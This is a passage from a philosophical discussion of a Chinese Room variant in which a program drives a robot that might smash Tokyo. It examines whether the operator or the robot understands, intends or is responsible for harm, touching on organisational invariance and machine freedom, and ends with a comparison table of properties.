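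The operator's innocence also has little to do with the program. Suppose someone phones him and tells him in English that his symbols are making a robot crush people. If he carries on, he is responsible for the deaths that follow, even though he still can't read Chinese and doesn't know which symbol moves which foot. He was innocent before the call because he didn't know he was harming anyone, like a courier who unknowingly delivers a bomb.

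Chalmers's test distinguishes destroying Tokyo from intending to destroy it. The same program could control a robot in a video game without any real building falling. Destroying Tokyo is therefore not an organisational invariant, and the robot can do it only because it has a physical body. The intention might be an organisational invariant, but whether it is about Tokyo may depend on the robot's past contact with the city.

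Responsibility also seems to require some kind of freedom, and people often object that computers can only do what we tell them to. Defending Cal, Hauser replies that if our evidence of freedom is that we feel free, we can't check whether anyone else is free, and if we ignore that feeling, it becomes hard to show that we are free ourselves. He argues that his opponents must show that some human acts are free in a way that no computer's could be. Neither Hauser nor Rapaport settles what freedom is.

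This is a good reply to anyone who thinks it is obvious that machines can't act freely. It doesn't show that the robot is responsible, though. A toddler can knock over a vase on purpose without being to blame, because toddlers don't yet understand why they shouldn't. Even if the robot meant to smash Tokyo, we would still need to know whether it could understand why that was wrong, and we can't learn that from the operator's report.

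The table compares these properties with those from earlier versions of the argument. The middle three columns list the conditions that must hold for the operator's report to be evidence that the program lacks the property.

| Property | Does the operator lack it at the start? | Would he notice gaining it? | If the program produced it, would he have it? | Is it an organisational invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
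| Understanding Chinese | Yes | Yes, in the ordinary sense of "understand" | Not necessarily | Disputed, and not entirely if meaning needs links with the world |
| Being conscious at all | No | No, since he is already conscious | Not necessarily | Disputed |
| Feeling pain or thirst | Yes, if he is comfortable and has had a drink | Yes | Not necessarily | Disputed |
| Loving a particular person | Yes | Usually | Not necessarily | Disputed, and not if love needs bodily changes |
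| Being able to solve problems | No | No, since he already can | Not necessarily | Yes, for problems that need only the right answer |
| Getting the right totals | Only if he has never learned to add | Not if he doesn't know the symbols are numerals | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Intending to smash Tokyo | Yes | Usually | Not necessarily | Disputed, and not entirely if the intention needs links with Tokyo |
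| Being responsible for the damage | Yes, while he doesn't know about it | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | No, because it depends on what actually happens |
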